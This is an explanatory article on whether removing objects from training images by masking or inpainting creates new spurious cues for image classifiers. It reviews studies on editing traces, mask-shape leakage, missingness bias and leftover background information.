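# Does masking or inpainting the main object in training images create new spurious cues for classifiers?

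## What is object removal, and why might it backfire?

Object removal means editing an image so that a chosen object no longer appears in it. Photographers use it to remove passers-by. Machine learning researchers use it on a classifier's training images, usually because they suspect that the classifier relies on something other than the labeled object.

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Developers collect images with known labels (the training set), and a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to lower its average error on them. The procedure doesn't specify which property of the image should decide the label, so the network can come to rely on any property that lowers the error. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, which normally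 comes from the same source as the training images.

That leaves room for a spurious cue, or shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. A classifier that relies on it fails when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cows well until a cow stands somewhere other than grass. An ordinary test set does not reveal this problem because its cows stand on grass too.

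The usual laboratory version is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, putting 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average test accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

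If the background is the problem, one remedy is to show the network images with the birds removed, by either masking or inpainting. Masking covers the object's region with a flat colour, noise or other content-free fill. Inpainting fills the region with plausible background made by an algorithm or a generative model.

### From photograph to edited copy

The editor first has to find the object. Some datasets include hand-drawn outlines. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used those in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. For other datasets, a segmentation model can mark the pixels belonging to each object. *SAM 3* (2025) describes one that takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and returns every matching object in the image. Such general models are large and can do badly on industrial or scientific pictures.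 Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, therefore trained a small detector, which for Waterbirds needed only 287 images with hand-labelled patches.

The result is a mask, which marks the pixels to replace and may follow the object's outline or be a rectangle around it. Editors often widen it by a few pixels, because a slightly tight outline leaves a rim of the object behind. *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026) notes that incomplete masks may leave fragments of the object, while overly large ones increase how much of the picture the model has to invent. Very large objects are a problem with any mask, so Shetty and colleagues did not remove objects that took up 30% or more of the image. *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023)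 sets a size limit for the same reason.

Then comes the fill. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tried most of the common ones side by side, all but the last of these:

- A flat colour sets every pixel in the region to the same value, usually grey or black.
- Noise gives the pixels random values; a variant shuffles pixel values within the region, which keeps the colours and destroys their arrangement.
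- Tiled background takes the largest rectangle of the picture that does not touch the object and repeats it across the hole.
- GAN inpainting uses a generative adversarial network, a filler network trained against a second network whose job is to tell its output from real photographs.
- Diffusion inpainting starts from noise in the hole and removes the noise in steps, guided by the surrounding picture.

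Flat colour and noise are masking, and the last two methods are inpainting. Tiling falls between the two because it uses real background texture, but in an arrangement no camera would record. Older inpainting algorithms also copied material from around the hole, and *Visual-Neural-Inspired Image Inpainting for Specific Objects-of-Interest Imaging* (2025) lists their typical faults as blurred textures, broken structures and content that does not fit the scene. Diffusion models often produce slightly better-looking results than GANs but need dozens of steps per image, which is why Roder and Schweighofer chose a GAN.

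Last, the edited picture needs a label, and here the choice depends entirely on what the researcher wants it for.

### Four uses

One use of object removal is to make training images labelled "not this class", as Chang and colleagues do. For example, a researcher can remove the duck from a photo of a duck on a lake and train the network to give "duck" a low probability on what is left. The lake then appears in images labelled "duck" and in images labelled "not duck", so it should lose its value as a cue.

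Another approach is to remove a companion object and keep the remaining labels. Shetty and colleagues found that their classifier often missed a keyboard when there was no monitor near it. To fix this, they erased an object such as the monitor, dropped its label, and kept training the network to report the main object, the keyboard, which always stayed in the image.

Removal can also provide empty backgrounds for new training images. Roder and Schweighofer separate each bird from its scene, inpaint the hole, and paste birds at random onto the emptied scenes. Each new image takes the label of the pasted bird, and the network never trains on the empty scenes alone.

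The remaining use involves no training. Researchers remove the object and count how often a trained model still gives the original label, to find out how much the model depends on the background. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) did this with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network still recognised some classes well without the object, including snorkel, bobsled and volleyball.

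### The objection, taken apart

The usual objection to object removal is that edited images have lower fidelity and a network will pick up on the flaws. This objection combines three claims that can be true or false independently.

1. Removal leaves old information behind.
2. Removal adds a trace of its own.
3. The trace goes with the label.

A leftover cue is information about the label that was in the original image and survives the edit. The most obvious example is the scene, but shadows and reflections also remain because they fall outside a mask drawn around the object. *OSOR* (2026), which compares current removal methods and introduces a new one, shows a competing method erasing the object cleanly but leaving its shadow and reflection. The edit doesn't create leftover cues, and they aren't always a defect. In the duck example, the lake is supposed to stay, because the "not duck" label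 is meant to teach the classifier that a lake doesn't imply a duck. When removal is used as a test, the leftover scene is what the test measures. A surviving reflection of the duck is more of a problem, because the duck hasn't been completely removed from the picture.

An editing trace is a detectable mark that the edit itself adds, such as a grey box, a seam, a smooth patch or altered pixel statistics. Inpainting leaves less obvious traces than a grey box does, but the evidence for them is good for common tools. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) separates three ways in which a normally inpainted image differs from a photograph: the generated content in the hole, the seam around it, and changes to the background. The inpainting tools it describes pass the whole picture through a compressing and decompressing network, which slightly alters even pixels far from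 the hole.

Object removal creates a new spurious cue only if the edits leave a detectable trace and that trace correlates with the label. Even visible edits can be harmless if they are spread evenly across the labels, while nearly perfect edits can mislead a classifier if they all occur under one label. The risk therefore depends mostly on how the edits are distributed, which is a matter of dataset design more than inpainting quality.

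### When a trace becomes useful

Call the trace A. Taken by itself, it helps to predict the label only if

P(label | A) ≠ P(label),

that is, if learning that an image carries the trace changes the odds of the label. The backgrounds in Waterbirds meet this condition with plenty to spare. In the figures given by *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images, but 85.2% of those with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background.

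Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs with a bird and 1,000 without. A researcher copies the bird photographs, inpaints the birds away, and adds the copies under the label "no bird". P(bird) is now 1/3 across all 3,000 images but zero among the edited ones. A network that can detect inpainting can therefore label all 1,000 copies correctly without using any feature of birds.

Suppose the researcher then makes a second set of copies from the same bird photographs, inpainting a patch of empty sky in each and keeping the label "bird". Half of the 4,000 images contain a bird, and so do half of the edited ones. The inpainting trace is as visible as before, but it no longer predicts the label on its own.

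Removing an object can create a new spurious cue even when the image keeps its label. For example, if someone covers the people in pictures of tennis rackets with grey boxes and edits no other pictures, every grey box appears with a racket. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) uses this example to motivate a more careful scheme.

The formula covers the trace only in isolation. A trace that is balanced over the whole dataset can still be informative in combination with something else, such as the type of scene. For instance, edited lake scenes might always be labeled "no bird" and edited forest scenes always "bird". The trace therefore has to be balanced within each type of scene as well as overall.

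An informative trace affects a network only if the network can detect it and learn it easily. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They made artificial images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly predicted the label, and varied the shapes' sizes. When the circle was much larger, a standard network relied on it too heavily, even though the square was the more reliable cue. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made several cues equally reliable and also found that networks come to rely on the easy ones. A large grey box is surely easy to learn, but it is much less clear whether a faint seam is.

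The best reason to take faint traces seriously comes from image compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings, assigned one setting to each class, and varied how often an image got its class's setting rather than a random one. People would hardly notice the differences. The stronger the link between setting and class, the better the trained network's features revealed the setting, and when the link was strong, the network's accuracy on ordinary test images fell. With no link, the features revealed the setting at close to chance level. So the two requirements aren't independent, because a network becomes good at detecting a subtle mark largely when the mark helps it predict the class. The experiment used compression rather than inpainting, and weak links did no noticeable harm to accuracy, so it makes the worry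 plausible but doesn't show how strongly an inpainting trace would affect a classifier.

### Why a trace that photographs lack can still do harm

One could object that these cues are harmless because ordinary photographs contain no grey boxes or inpainting seams. If a network learns that a seam means "no bird", it would never apply that rule to an ordinary photograph.

The object-free copies were supposed to make the background useless as a cue. If the network can classify those copies by their seams, they give it no reason to stop relying on the background, and it can go on treating water as a sign of waterbirds in every unedited picture. The augmentation has then taken time and achieved little. Plumb and colleagues expect the same result from any new cue that edited training images introduce.

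Object removal can also distort evaluation. A model that has learned the trace left by editing will do well on edited test images for the wrong reason, making the augmentation look like a success. A model that has never trained on edits can react to the fill instead of to the absence of the object. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a standard network's predictions concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified one picture of a flatworm with scattered black squares as a crossword puzzle. Such a change would be very misleading as evidence of what the missing region contributed. Training the network on pictures with random patches blacked out reduced the effect considerably.

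A classifier that learned to associate erasure marks with "no bird" can also apply that rule after training, because people edit photographs. Erasing a litter bin from a picture of a gull, for example, may leave the same kind of mark. The closest parallel I know of is a watermark in ImageNet.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, traces it to the class "carton", where many training images but no validation images carry the watermark. A standard network scored 48% on the validation cartons, compared with 76% over all classes. That gap alone is weak evidence, since some classes are harder than others. But when the researchers laid a similar watermark over every validation image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while overall accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by less than 8 points, so part of the overall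 drop probably comes from the watermark obscuring the picture.

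## Does the shape of the covered region give the object away?

Covering a giraffe with flat grey along its exact outline removes every pixel of the animal but leaves a giraffe-shaped patch. This is an example of mask leakage, in which the shape, size or position of the removed region carries information about the label.

The simplest remedy for an editing trace does not prevent mask leakage. In the bird example, that remedy was a second set of copies with a patch of sky inpainted. Only the "no bird" copies have inpainted regions shaped like birds, so a network that can detect those shapes can still tell the two sets apart without using any visible bird.

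The harm from a revealing hole depends on why the researcher removed the object. Suppose the researcher masks monitors to stop a network from relying on them to recognise keyboards. A monitor-shaped hole can predict the keyboard about as well as the monitor did, so the masking may do little to reduce that reliance. In a test of background reliance, the network may recognise the removed object from the shape of the hole, and the researcher will then wrongly attribute the result to the background.

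### The information in a mask

Call the edited image X′ and the mask M. The mutual information between label and mask is

I(label; M) = H(label) − H(label | M),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It gives the number of bits by which knowing the mask reduces uncertainty about the label, and it is zero if the masks are distributed in the same way for every label.

With a flat grey fill, a short program can recover the mask by marking every connected region of exactly that grey. Whenever some procedure can compute M from X′, the edited image holds at least as much information about the label as the mask does, because a computation can't add information that its input lacked:

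I(label; X′) ≥ I(label; M).

This inequality doesn't depend on the fill, so it applies to grey, noise and inpainting as long as the network can locate the hole. If the network can locate the hole only roughly, the same argument holds for the rough version of the mask.

Suppose a dataset is half giraffes and half sheep, with the animals covered, and 90% of the covered regions are taller than wide for giraffes and wider than tall for sheep. Knowing only whether a region is tall or wide then gives about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell the classes apart, and a classifier using only this cue is right 90% of the time.

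There are two ways to avoid the inequality. One is to make the hole impossible to locate, which inpainting tries to do. The other is to choose masks that are independent of the label. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does this by making its masks independent of both image and class, so I(label; M) is exactly zero. That works for a benchmark that deletes arbitrary patches, but it is much less useful for object removal, because a mask chosen without regard to the image will usually miss the object.

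### Masks that nearly replace the picture

The benchmark comes from the evaluation of explanations, a neighbouring field where researchers ran into mask leakage early. An attribution method scores each pixel by how much it mattered to a network's prediction. To check the scores, researchers can delete the highest-scoring pixels from every image, train a new network on what is left, and see how far accuracy falls. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall a lot.

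Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the new network can get its accuracy from the pattern of deletions instead. They split the information in the edited image as follows:

I(label; X′) = I(label; X′ | M) + I(label; M) − I(label; M | X′).

The term I(label; X′ | M) is the information the remaining pixels add about the label once the mask is known, and the test is meant to measure only this. The subtracted term is the information the mask would still add once the edited image is known. If the hole is plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the subtracted term is zero and the result includes all of I(label; M). This matters in practice because, with two equally common labels, an ideal classifier with I bits of information about the label is right at least (1 + I)/2 of the time.

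Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. A network that saw only the black-and-white masks from one attribution method, with no picture content, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the same kind of network on complete photographs. They also trained a tiny three-layer network to find the filled pixels, and it made almost no errors with a flat fill.

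The effect on the test was severe. Networks retrained on images missing the top 10% of pixels, as ranked by the same attribution method, scored 74.9%. With the top 70% missing, retrained networks still scored 73.7%. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that most of the supposedly important pixels hardly mattered.

Rong and colleagues then replaced the flat fill with one that sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Their detector was much worse at identifying those pixels, and the two accuracies dropped to 69.7% and 66.5%. Filling the gaps with a GAN hid the deletions even better, but sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body.

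The 80% figure shouldn't be applied to object outlines. The masks behind that figure were generated to explain a trained network's prediction, so the scatter of deleted pixels can encode that prediction. A hand-drawn outline isn't derived from a classifier's prediction. The near-perfect detection of flat fills applies more generally.

### Silhouettes and boxes

The most informative measurements for masks that follow real objects come from photographs of people. Several methods for reducing gender bias hide the people in photographs, on the assumption that this removes the information about their gender. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption on two large photo collections, COCO and OpenImages.

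COCO has no gender labels, so Meister and colleagues derived them from its captions. An image received a label if two of its five captions contained a word such as "man" or "girl", and they discarded images whose captions contained both male and female words. The labels therefore reflect the gender that annotators perceived. Meister and colleagues reject automated gender recognition and used the classifier only to find out what information the images contain.

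The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers trained a separate copy for each way of hiding part of the picture and tested it on images with the same part hidden. They measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen "female" image higher than a randomly chosen "male" one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, even though 69.2% of the COCO images are labeled "male".

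| What the network saw | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| White silhouette on black | 74.8% |
| White box on black | 58.0% |
| Background, with the person covered along the outline | 79.6% |
| Background, with the person covered by a box | 70.8% |

The silhouette result measures mask leakage directly, because a white silhouette on black is the mask. The score falls by 16.8 points when a box replaces the silhouette, so most of what the mask reveals about gender is in the outline. A silhouette can show hair length, clothing and posture. To test how much posture reveals, the researchers trained a network on the positions of 17 points on the body, and it scored 64.8%. When they scaled the poses to one size and centred them, the score was 58.0%.

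The information left in the box seems to be mainly its size. People labelled female filled 18% of the image on average and people labelled male 13%, apparently because the dataset has more close-ups of women and more distant shots of men playing sport. The position of the box's centre was almost useless by itself, at 51.5%.

The two results with the background visible are harder to interpret. Covering the person with a box instead of along the outline lowers the score by 8.8 points, but the box hides a margin of background as well as the outline. That margin can contain a handbag or a skateboard, both of which were among the objects most strongly associated with one gender. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop comes from losing the outline and how much from losing the objects.

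The 70.8% AUC also doesn't measure the background alone, because the hole is still in the image and a box on its own already gives 58.0%. Subtracting one from the other wouldn't isolate the background's contribution, since AUC points aren't additive and the box and the scene may carry some of the same information. Separating the two would require testing the same backgrounds with holes taken from unrelated pictures, and the study has no such condition.

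Meister and colleagues take these scores as evidence that backgrounds differ by gender. They are very likely right, since a simple classifier given only the list of objects in each COCO image reached 75.4%. But some of the 79.6% probably comes from the outline, so that score overstates the background's contribution.

The COCO results are stable. Covering the person in white instead of black changed the scores from 79.6% to 78.4% and from 70.8% to 70.7%. Balancing the genders made little difference, and a network pretrained without pictures of people still scored 74.1% on silhouettes. On OpenImages, the box scored 63.1% with its background and 62.2% without it, which suggests the background added little. The 62.2% is less reliable, though, because it fell to 58.7% with a different fill colour.

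Gender is hard to infer from an outline, because men and women have much the same shape. Object classes such as giraffes and buses differ more in shape, so the outline of the covered region probably reveals more about them, but these experiments didn't measure that.

### Classifiers that have never seen a mask

The networks of Rong and Meister trained on masks or masked images, so they could learn what the holes mean. An ordinary classifier without such training may still react to a hole's shape. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a procedure that adjusts the outline of a plain shape to maximise a classifier's confidence in a chosen class. Shape alone can therefore carry class information for these networks, although an optimised shape need not look like any natural outline.

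Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with real object outlines. They took ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly and masked the object along its outline. For comparison, they cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The scrambled mask covers the same amount of the image but no longer has the object's shape.

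Scrambling the mask usually uncovers part of the object, which should raise accuracy, but with black or grey fill, accuracy rose much less than expected for classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks. For T-shirts, the network could even be more accurate with the whole shirt covered than with parts of it showing. The fill colour also helps the network recognise some objects. Sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey, so a region filled with the matching colour looks like a crude drawing of the object.

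The same combination can point to a wrong class. The network often classified blacked-out prairie grouse as "black grouse". It also mistook masked bee-eaters, which are colourful birds, for kites or vultures. So a researcher who removes objects to measure reliance on the background may overestimate that reliance for sunglasses and underestimate it for grouse.

Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking to avoid this problem. A convolutional network applies small filters to the image, then to the output of those filters, through many layers. A sharp edge around a hole activates the filters that respond to edges. Layer masking carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each filtering step, it extends the visible part slightly into the hole, using averages of neighbouring values, so there is no sudden edge for the filters to detect. Values that depend only on the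 hole never reach the next layer.

When small square patches were removed in random order, accuracy averaged over all amounts removed was 18% with black fill, 24% with grey and 58% with layer masking. Layer masking also depended least on mask shape in the scrambling test. However, it is mostly a tool for testing, because it changes how the network runs and needs the mask for every image. It does not produce edited photographs for an ordinary training set.

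### The colour of the fill

The low scores for black and grey patches reflect missingness bias, the tendency of a network to react to the fill itself. Jain and colleagues, whose network classified a blacked-out flatworm as a crossword puzzle, also tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. These gave much the same results as black. Blurring did less harm but left enough content visible for a person to guess the label.

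The researchers compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, usually 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Because a transformer can process any number of tokens, the researchers could delete the covered ones instead of filling them in. By the time a quarter of the picture was missing, the convolutional network's changed predictions had little to do with its original ones. The transformer either kept its original prediction or switched to a related one.

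Part of that advantage comes from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for both networks, the transformer was still much less biased than the convolutional network, though deleting tokens worked better. They also removed people from 21,634 COCO photographs and checked whether the predictions for other objects changed. The transformer with deleted tokens gave more consistent predictions than the convolutional network with black fill.

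Masking can bias transformers too, though. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out patches of brain scans and found that a transformer's predictions shifted towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. They reduced the shift by adding a simple linear correction to the network's outputs, without changing the rest of the network, which suggests that much of the bias is shallow.

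Token deletion hides a mask's colour from a transformer but not its shape, because the remaining tokens keep their positions and the gaps between them reveal the shape to within a patch. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe the method as making a transformer completely insensitive to both, which is too strong for shape. A transformer that has never trained with missing tokens may well ignore the gaps, but one that trains on them could learn to use them.

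Training on masked images makes grey patches less of a problem but can make the shape of the hole more of one. A network handles grey patches badly because they are unfamiliar, and Jain and colleagues largely fixed this by training on images with random patches removed. Giraffe-shaped holes, however, do predict giraffes, so training on more of them can strengthen the network's reliance on their shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi found part of this pattern in a ResNet-50 whose training had included random grey areas. It coped far better with masking in general but still seemed to use the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths. For someone preparing a training set, the shape of the hole is therefore a more lasting problem than its colour.

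### Would a rectangle solve it?

The usual response is to cover the object's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. Chang and colleagues used rectangular masks on their training images. A box hides the outline, and in the gender experiments, using a box instead of a silhouette removed about two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

A box still has a height, a width and a place in the picture. The giraffe-and-sheep calculation used only whether the hole was tall or wide, so its result is the same with boxes. A box therefore helps a good deal when the classes differ mainly in outline, as men and women do in photographs, and much less when they differ in size or proportions.

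A box also deletes more of the background. The difference is tiny for a pizza that fills the frame, but the box around a diagonally held baseball bat is mostly background. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of sunglasses, where a researcher might want to keep the nose and ears visible to see whether the network relies on them. They add that a rectangle could itself suggest a class, such as "crate".

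There is a little evidence on how the extra deletion in training affects accuracy. Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?*, trained two video models to recognise actions such as tearing something in two, and covered the objects in about half of the training examples. On uncovered videos of the actions they had trained on, one model scored 12.9% after training without masks, 12.5% with outline masks and 11.8% with boxes. The other scored 8.7%, 8.8% and 7.9%. Fukuzawa and colleagues conclude that the models use object shape as a cue, and that hiding it may help reduce their reliance on objects. The differences are small, and as with the gender results, we can't tell whether they come from losing the outline or losing the surroundings.

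*MGOE* (2026) studies a different task, leaving unwanted objects out of 3D scenes reconstructed from photographs, and reports lower background error with box-shaped fills than with object-shaped ones. It suggests that the changed boundary may explain the difference, but notes that the amount of picture removed also changed.

Covering every object with a box of the same dimensions would remove size and proportions as cues. But the box would have to fit the largest object in the dataset, so it would delete much of the scene around a small object, and its position would still follow the object's.

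## What does the rest of the image still reveal?

Object removal ideally changes only the pixels inside the mask. Removing a keyboard from a photograph of an office, for example, leaves the monitor, the desk, the colour of the light, and faint marks of the camera and the file format. Any of these leftover cues can predict the label, and a network trained on the original photographs could have learned them too.

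### Backgrounds without their objects

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how well a classifier can do with the background alone. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, with 5,045 training and 450 test images each. Random guessing on this dataset, ImageNet-9, gives 11.1%. They then removed the objects in three ways:

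- For the black silhouette, an algorithm called GrabCut traced the object, and the researchers filled its outline with black.
- For the black box, they filled the object's bounding box with black.
- For the tiled box, they filled the bounding box with tiled background.

They avoided learned inpainting because a model that has seen many insects on flowers might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would reveal the label again.

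The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version, keeping each image's original class label, and tested it on all the others. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, they cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes.

| Training images | Test: same kind as in training | Test: whole photographs | Test: objects on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
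| Black silhouette | 70.9 | 48.9 | 18.7 |
| Black box | 54.3 | 42.1 | 15.4 |
| Tiled box | 50.3 | 49.1 | 17.1 |
| Whole photographs | 86.0 | 86.0 | 53.6 |

The tiled box gives the best estimate of how much the background helps classification. A network trained on images with the tiled box classified about half of them correctly and did almost as well on whole photographs, so it mostly learned properties of real scenes. The researchers also removed test images in which a second, unboxed animal was still visible, so the score doesn't come from objects left uncovered.

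The 70.9% for black silhouettes doesn't measure background alone. Part of the 16.6-point lead over the black box could come from the outline, part from the strip of scenery between outline and box, and part from bits of the object that GrabCut missed. On whole photographs, which contain no black silhouettes, the same network fell to 48.9%, no better than the network trained on tiled boxes, so the outline probably explains much of the lead. Xiao and colleagues summarise all three results as roughly 40–50%, a range that excludes the 70.9%.

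The black-box and tiled images show the same scenery, but accuracy was 4 points higher on the black-box images. A black rectangle clearly shows the object's size and position, and tiling only partly obscures them. To estimate how much this information helps, the researchers tested a network trained on objects against plain black. It had never seen a background but could have learned how large each kind of object usually is. It scored 23.6% on the black-box images and 22.6% on the tiled ones, about twice the rate of guessing. A network trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds scored about 15% on both. The boxes do give away some information about the object, but much too little to account for the 50%.

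### When the object goes and the label stays

The last column of the table shows that removing objects can make classifiers rely more on the background, a cue they already used. The three networks trained without objects scored between 15% and 19% when the correct object appeared on a random background, compared with 53.6% for the network trained on whole photographs. They scored between 38% and 46% when the new background came from the object's own class, because they had learned to classify scenery and made little use of the object.

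In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Suppose a researcher inpaints every bird away and adds the copies to the training set under their original labels, "waterbird" or "landbird". The copies now make up half of the training set, and only their backgrounds predict the label. A network can therefore lower its error on them only by learning the shortcut that the researcher wanted to suppress. Chang and colleagues avoid this by labelling the copies "not this class".

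Training images can accidentally keep a class label after the object has been removed. Some standard training recipes blank out a random rectangle in each picture and keep the label, even if the rectangle completely covers a small object. This could explain a result from Fatima and colleagues. A ResNet-50 trained with a recipe that included random erasing did better than a plainly trained one on ordinary ImageNet photographs (80.3% against 76.1%), but worse on objects placed in the corner of an unrelated background (36.4% against 46.6% for the largest objects). The recipe also changed several other things, including mixing pairs of images, so erasing may have had little to do with the result.

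Xiao's networks trained only on object-free images. Their scores show the effect of this training in the extreme case, but we can't tell from them how much harm a small share of such images would do.

### Filling the hole

The black and tiled fills in ImageNet-9 are crude, and a cleaner removal might leave fewer cues. The best comparison comes from a wildlife study, *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues, 2026). It tested networks that match photographs of the same individual jaguar, a task that should depend on the animal's coat pattern. The researchers removed the jaguar from 371 test photographs in two ways, either leaving a black hole in its shape or using a diffusion model to fill the region with vegetation. They then divided each network's matching score on these backgrounds by its score on the cut-out jaguars.

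Over 102 networks, the median ratio was 0.44 with the black hole and 0.32 with the hole inpainted, a drop of about a quarter. A ResNet-50 with no training on jaguars went from 1.13 to 0.91, so it matched the empty backgrounds nearly as well as the animals. A network trained on wildlife went from 0.85 to 0.52. These ratios somewhat overstate the background's influence, because even a random ranking of the photographs would score above zero. Still, the comparison suggests that a visible outline inflates a background score but is not its main source. The gender experiments of Meister and colleagues did not include this comparison.

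In a related experiment, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, replaced one object in each COCO photograph with a randomly chosen one. They then trained a small network to identify the original object from the edited picture and a box marking its location. Its first guess among 80 classes was correct 16.3% of the time, and its top five guesses included the correct class 42.8% of the time. Random guessing would give 1.25% and 6.25%. A simpler method that used only which other objects were present scored 1.5%.

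That result is weaker evidence about scenery than it looks. The network received the box as an input, which gave it the size, proportions and position of the missing object. Random picking is also easy to beat, because people are by far the most common objects in COCO and always guessing "person" would probably do better.

### Backgrounds that still give the original label

For ImageNet, Fatima and colleagues removed objects more realistically than black boxes or tiles do. They gave each object's bounding box to Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, which traced the object inside. They widened the traced mask with a 15-pixel kernel, adding about seven pixels on each side. LaMa, an inpainting network built for large holes, then filled the region.

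They tested ConvNeXt-Base, a strong convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs. Besides snorkels and volleyballs, the classes it recognised best without their objects included gondola, canoe and geyser. Accuracy tended to be higher for classes whose objects are small or off-centre. The researchers call this correlation weak and interpret it as greater reliance on the background, but removing a small object also leaves more of the picture in place.

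Next, they cut out each object's bounding box, shrank it to one of three sizes, and pasted it onto either the object's own inpainted background or a random one. When the object was in the centre and filled a quarter of the picture, ConvNeXt-Base scored 79.8% on the object's own background and 67.4% on a random one. When the object filled a sixteenth, it scored 59.6% and 20.2%. A ResNet-50 fell from 72.4% to 55.9% at the larger of these sizes and from 45.8% to 11.8% at the smaller.

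In a harder version, Fatima and colleagues took objects from classes that networks recognise mainly by the object itself, nearly all of them dog breeds, and pasted them onto the most revealing backgrounds. With the larger objects in the centre, ConvNeXt-Base scored 83.2% on the objects' own backgrounds and 45.4% on the revealing ones. With the object in the corner, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 17.0%. They say the inpainted backgrounds still contain cues that help the network predict the background's own label.

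These gaps have more than one cause. The object's own background can help the classifier, and a random background can mislead it by suggesting another class. The pasted crop is also a rectangle that includes some scenery around the object, and that scenery blends better into its original image than into another.

Some of the "empty" backgrounds may also have still contained the object. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure left an object in place if ImageNet's annotators had drawn no box around it. They checked the boxes with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. Its boxes overlapped the annotators' by 0.87 on average, where 1 means identical, although 139 of the 1,000 classes fell below 0.8. They conclude that the number of missed objects is negligible.

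The check is better evidence that the boxes are accurate than that the backgrounds are free of animals. Average overlap can be high even if some pictures contain a second, unboxed animal, and comparing boxes on the original photographs doesn't show what the inpainted ones contain. Running the detector on the inpainted images would have been more direct and might also have caught objects that the inpainting model had put back.

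### Marks of the camera and the source

Some leftover cues are hard for a person to see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. The researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph. With only a thin frame left, the encoders could no longer recognise what the picture showed.

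A simple classifier could still use the encoders' output to predict which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Its accuracy was above 20% for every encoder trained on pairs of images and captions, and above 30% for some, compared with 11.1% for guessing. No photographer's work was in both the training and test sets, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a photographer's style.

Masking the object will not remove a mark like this. The mark is usually harmless, since there is little reason for cats and dogs to be photographed with different cameras. It can matter a great deal if the classes come from different sources, for instance if one hospital supplied most of the images of sick patients and another most of the images of healthy ones.

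### X-rays without lungs

Hiding the relevant region gives the most striking results in medical images. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset, and trained networks to recognise five conditions. They made versions with the lungs blacked out, along the outline or as a box, and versions with everything except the lungs blacked out, then trained a separate set of networks on each version. They measured performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

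All the networks did well on the kind of image they had trained on. Scores for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even with the whole box around the lungs blacked out, the lowest score for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia.

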